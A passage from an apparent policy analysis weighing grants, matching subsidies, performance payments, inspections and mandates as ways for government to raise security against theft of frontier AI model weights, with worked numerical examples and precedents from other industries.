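Each lab responds to the block grant by cutting its own spending by $67 million, and nothing else changes. Under the match, each extra dollar of security costs the lab 50 cents and saves it at least 51 cents in expected losses, so the lab claims the full amount. It adds $67 million of its own, total spending rises by $133 million, and the yearly chance of theft falls from 0.4 to about 0.2 per cent.

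Nearly all of this gain depends on the floor. Without it, the government would pay half of the first $133 million that each lab spends on security, which the lab would have spent anyway.

The table relaxes the assumptions one at a time.

| Terms and response | Extra security from $1bn | Extra per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Block grant, labs cut a dollar for each public dollar | $0 | $0 |
| Block grant, labs cut 30 cents for each public dollar | $0.7bn | $0.70 |
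| Match with floor, as above | $2bn | $2.00 |
| Match with floor, a quarter of the claimed increase is relabelled | $1.5bn | $1.50 |
| Match with floor, labs' budgets would have grown 17 per cent anyway | $0 | $0 |

The last row is the most worrying in the case of AI labs, because 17 per cent growth would be slow for them. If the floor stays at $782 million, each lab can claim the full match for growth it had already planned.

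The government would also spend money slowly under the match. Even without the cap, the five labs would together claim only about $347 million a year, because further security would save them less than half its price. To spend $1 billion in one year, the government would have to pay a larger share or relax the floor.

### Leaving part of the loss with the lab

A deductible counters the moral hazard that a loss guarantee creates, but a lab can get around the deductible by buying private insurance for its share of the loss.

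Many older Americans buy private insurance to cover their share of the charges under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Marika Cabral and Neale Mahoney estimated in 2019 that these policies raise a patient's Medicare spending by about 22 per cent. Taxpayers bear much of the extra cost, so the private insurers have little reason to prevent it.

A government that guaranteed a lab's losses could ban the lab from buying private insurance for the deductible. Alternatively, it could allow that insurance only if the insurer inspected the lab, since an insurer that charged careless labs more would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

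Grants could similarly require a lab to repay the money if a thief gets in after the lab broke the security conditions. This would make it harder for the lab to pass the blame to the government, but it would do little to encourage precautions. If the yearly chance of theft were 0.4 per cent and the lab had to repay three years of the grants above, or $200 million, it would expect to lose at most $800,000 a year. The requirement would also give the lab another reason to hide a theft.

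### Paying for results

Labs gain from relabelling spending as security only when the government pays them based on what they spend. It could instead pay for security that passes a test, for example by giving a lab $100 million if an NSA team failed to reach the lab's model weights within six months. The lab could then choose the cheapest way to resist the attack.

This only partly solves crowding out, because a lab that was already secure would collect $100 million without changing anything. The government could instead pay for improvement since an earlier test, but then a lab would gain by doing badly on that test.

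In the 1980s and 1990s, American job-training agencies earned bonuses based partly on how many trainees had jobs when they left. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in 2004 that agencies chose when to record departures so as to raise their bonuses, and that this made the training less effective.

Security tests also give people a reason to cheat outright. In 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee did better against mock attackers than computer simulations had predicted. The Energy Department's inspector general reported the next year that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations beforehand.

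#### When the tested part improves and the rest gets worse

Paying for results can do harm even if nobody cheats. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus.

Suppose a lab has 100 security staff, half working on its network and half on detecting spies among its employees. A thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting the weights by each route, or about 2 per cent in total. The government then offers a bonus based on network tests, and the lab moves 30 people from spy detection to the network. The network risk falls to 0.5 per cent, but the risk from spies rises to 3 per cent. The lab earns its bonus even though its total risk has risen to about 3.5 per cent.

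Matching subsidies and spending floors have the same weakness, because they reward spending that appears in the accounts. A lab can show an invoice for a new monitoring system. A rule that makes researchers wait for a second person's approval may do more to stop a thief, but the lab mainly loses time, which is hard to claim as an expense.

Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The government could pay the lab for network test results and vet the lab's employees itself, so that the lab's staff wouldn't have to divide their time between vetting and the network.

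### What testers and examiners can verify

A successful test attack proves that a lab has a weakness, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the lab is secure. An attacker with an even chance of success on each attempt would still fail four times in a row about one time in 16, so a lab that survives a year of quarterly tests could still be very insecure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack has less than a 0.4 per cent chance of success, a lab would have to survive about 750 independent tests.

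Testers can record how far they got, how long it took and which alarms went off. These records are a better basis for payment than a pass or fail result, but they cover only the methods the testers tried. Testers can trick an employee with a false phone call, but they can't threaten the employee's family, as a foreign intelligence service might.

Testers also have far less time than the several years that RAND's SL5 benchmark gives an attacker. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month test of a civilian federal agency by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Commercial tests typically last two or three months.

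Examiners working inside a lab could check whether two people really approve each access to the weights, whether the monitoring is switched on and whether the staff in the security budget do security work. This access would also make it harder for labs to relabel other spending as security spending. RAND's reviewers reportedly lacked it when they rated OpenAI and Anthropic.

The alternative, taking a company's word for its security, has worked badly. Mitch and colleagues recount that the Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample of them in 2019, some lacked basic protections such as two-step login. Health regulators also found widespread failings when they began to audit organisations that had mostly assessed themselves.

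Outside checks can fail too. Some companies that handle payment cards got security certificates despite serious weaknesses, because the approved scanning tools had missed known flaws. An examiner can't check for flaws that nobody has discovered, and may not notice an employee working for an attacker if that employee follows every rule until the theft.

Examiners would at least have only a handful of frontier labs to cover, so the government could afford a permanent team at each. By contrast, the health regulator at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* models its proposed examiners on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

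### Help that labs cannot buy

Classified intelligence and tests using secret methods carry less risk of crowding out, though a lab could still cancel its commercial tests if the NSA tested it for free. The government could prevent this by helping only labs that continue their own testing.

The help also has to be useful. An industry interviewee told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get for themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives make decisions. A briefing on whether a foreign agency is trying to steal frontier models could lead a lab to change its budget, while a list of suspicious internet addresses probably wouldn't.

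Secrecy limits who can use the information. An employee with a security clearance may have to read a report in a special room and may be unable to discuss it with most colleagues. The government can instead write a short version that leaves out its sources. More people can read that version, but it contains less information.

Government vetting has a modest record in other industries. High-risk chemical plants had to check their staff against a terrorist watchlist until Congress let the programme lapse in 2023, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such lists can flag innocent people, and they do little to find an employee who would steal a model for money.

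Free help can also take staff away from other public work. The Pentagon's test teams already struggle to meet demand, and CISA lost test staff in early 2025. Unless the government hires more people, a team that works at a lab for eight months is unavailable to test military networks during that time.

### Requiring security instead of paying for it

Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thinks labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A binding rule would make labs spend more without replacing their money with public money.

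In the example above, a rule requiring each lab to spend $916 million a year would achieve as much as the match with a floor. Each lab would spend $133 million more and save $97 million in expected losses, for a net cost of $36 million. A rule requiring the best amount for society, $1.243 billion, would cost each lab about $280 million a year after subtracting the expected losses it avoids. That is about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace. If the only burden were financial, a subsidy for a lab of that size would be hard to justify.

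There are three main arguments for paying anyway:

- **Speed.** Congress would have to pass a law, and officials would then have to write standards. Agencies can offer tests and briefings under powers they already have. But a large cash programme also needs Congress, and telecoms carriers waited years for full payment to replace Chinese equipment. This argument is better for help in kind than for cash.
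- **Foreign competition.** Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers while Chinese ones face nothing similar. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, according to Mehta. Both could slow development. Reimbursing a lab's security bill wouldn't recover that time, so the argument supports funding tools that reduce the delay. A rival that steals the model also catches up, which makes weak security a poor way to stay ahead.
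- **Capabilities that only states have.** A rule can't sensibly require a lab to buy something that no company sells. This is the most convincing argument, but it doesn't cover the ordinary security that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly still lack.

A requirement has the same measurement problem as a subsidy. If officials can't tell whether a lab has reached SL4, they can't enforce a rule requiring it. A lab that has to satisfy an inspector may also concentrate on the checklist and neglect the rest of its security.

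### Combining rules and public help

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketched three ways to apply similar rules to AI and a fourth that relies on voluntary cooperation. One claim in the last column below is an inference, that labs would try to recover their costs through federal contract prices.

| Model | Who must comply | What a lab risks by falling short | What the public would pay for |
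|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, a halt to training, public exposure | Inspectors and attack tests |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Federal business | An approval office, and perhaps part of the labs' costs through contract prices |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Their certificate and reputation | Little |
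| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Customers who care about security | Intelligence, tests and vetting |

They expect the first model to produce the most security and the heaviest burden on labs, and the last to produce the least of both. This is their judgement, because they found too little public data to say which kind of rule had worked best in other industries.

The first model already combines a requirement with free help. Labs would have to pay for their own protection, while government teams would test the labs with the riskiest AI models by attacking their systems. The illustrative fines for critical failures start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. If inspectors found the failure, a lab that saved $280 million a year by ignoring the rule would lose more than that in fines within two months.

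The example sorts developers into tiers by the computing used to train a model, and the strictest rules start at 10^26 calculations. A lab that found a more efficient training method could stay below that threshold and avoid those rules, even if its model were just as worth stealing.

Approval for federal use would require more security for more sensitive data, up to SL5 for models that handle secret intelligence. It could arrive sooner because it builds on existing purchasing rules. But it would apply only to labs that wanted federal contracts, and a lab with many private customers could decide that SL5 wasn't worth the effort.

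Congress could apply these approaches differently at each security level. It could require SL3 now without paying for it, since labs can buy most of what they need. For SL4, it could set a deadline and match part of labs' extra spending until then, with the public share falling each year. That would reward labs for acting early, whereas paying after the deadline would mostly cover spending that was already required. For SL5, the government would supply what labs can't buy and require the rest only once it was available.

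Labs would then have a reason to lobby for a later deadline, because each postponement could bring more payments. Congress could reduce that incentive by setting the last payment date separately, so that delaying the rule wouldn't extend the subsidy.
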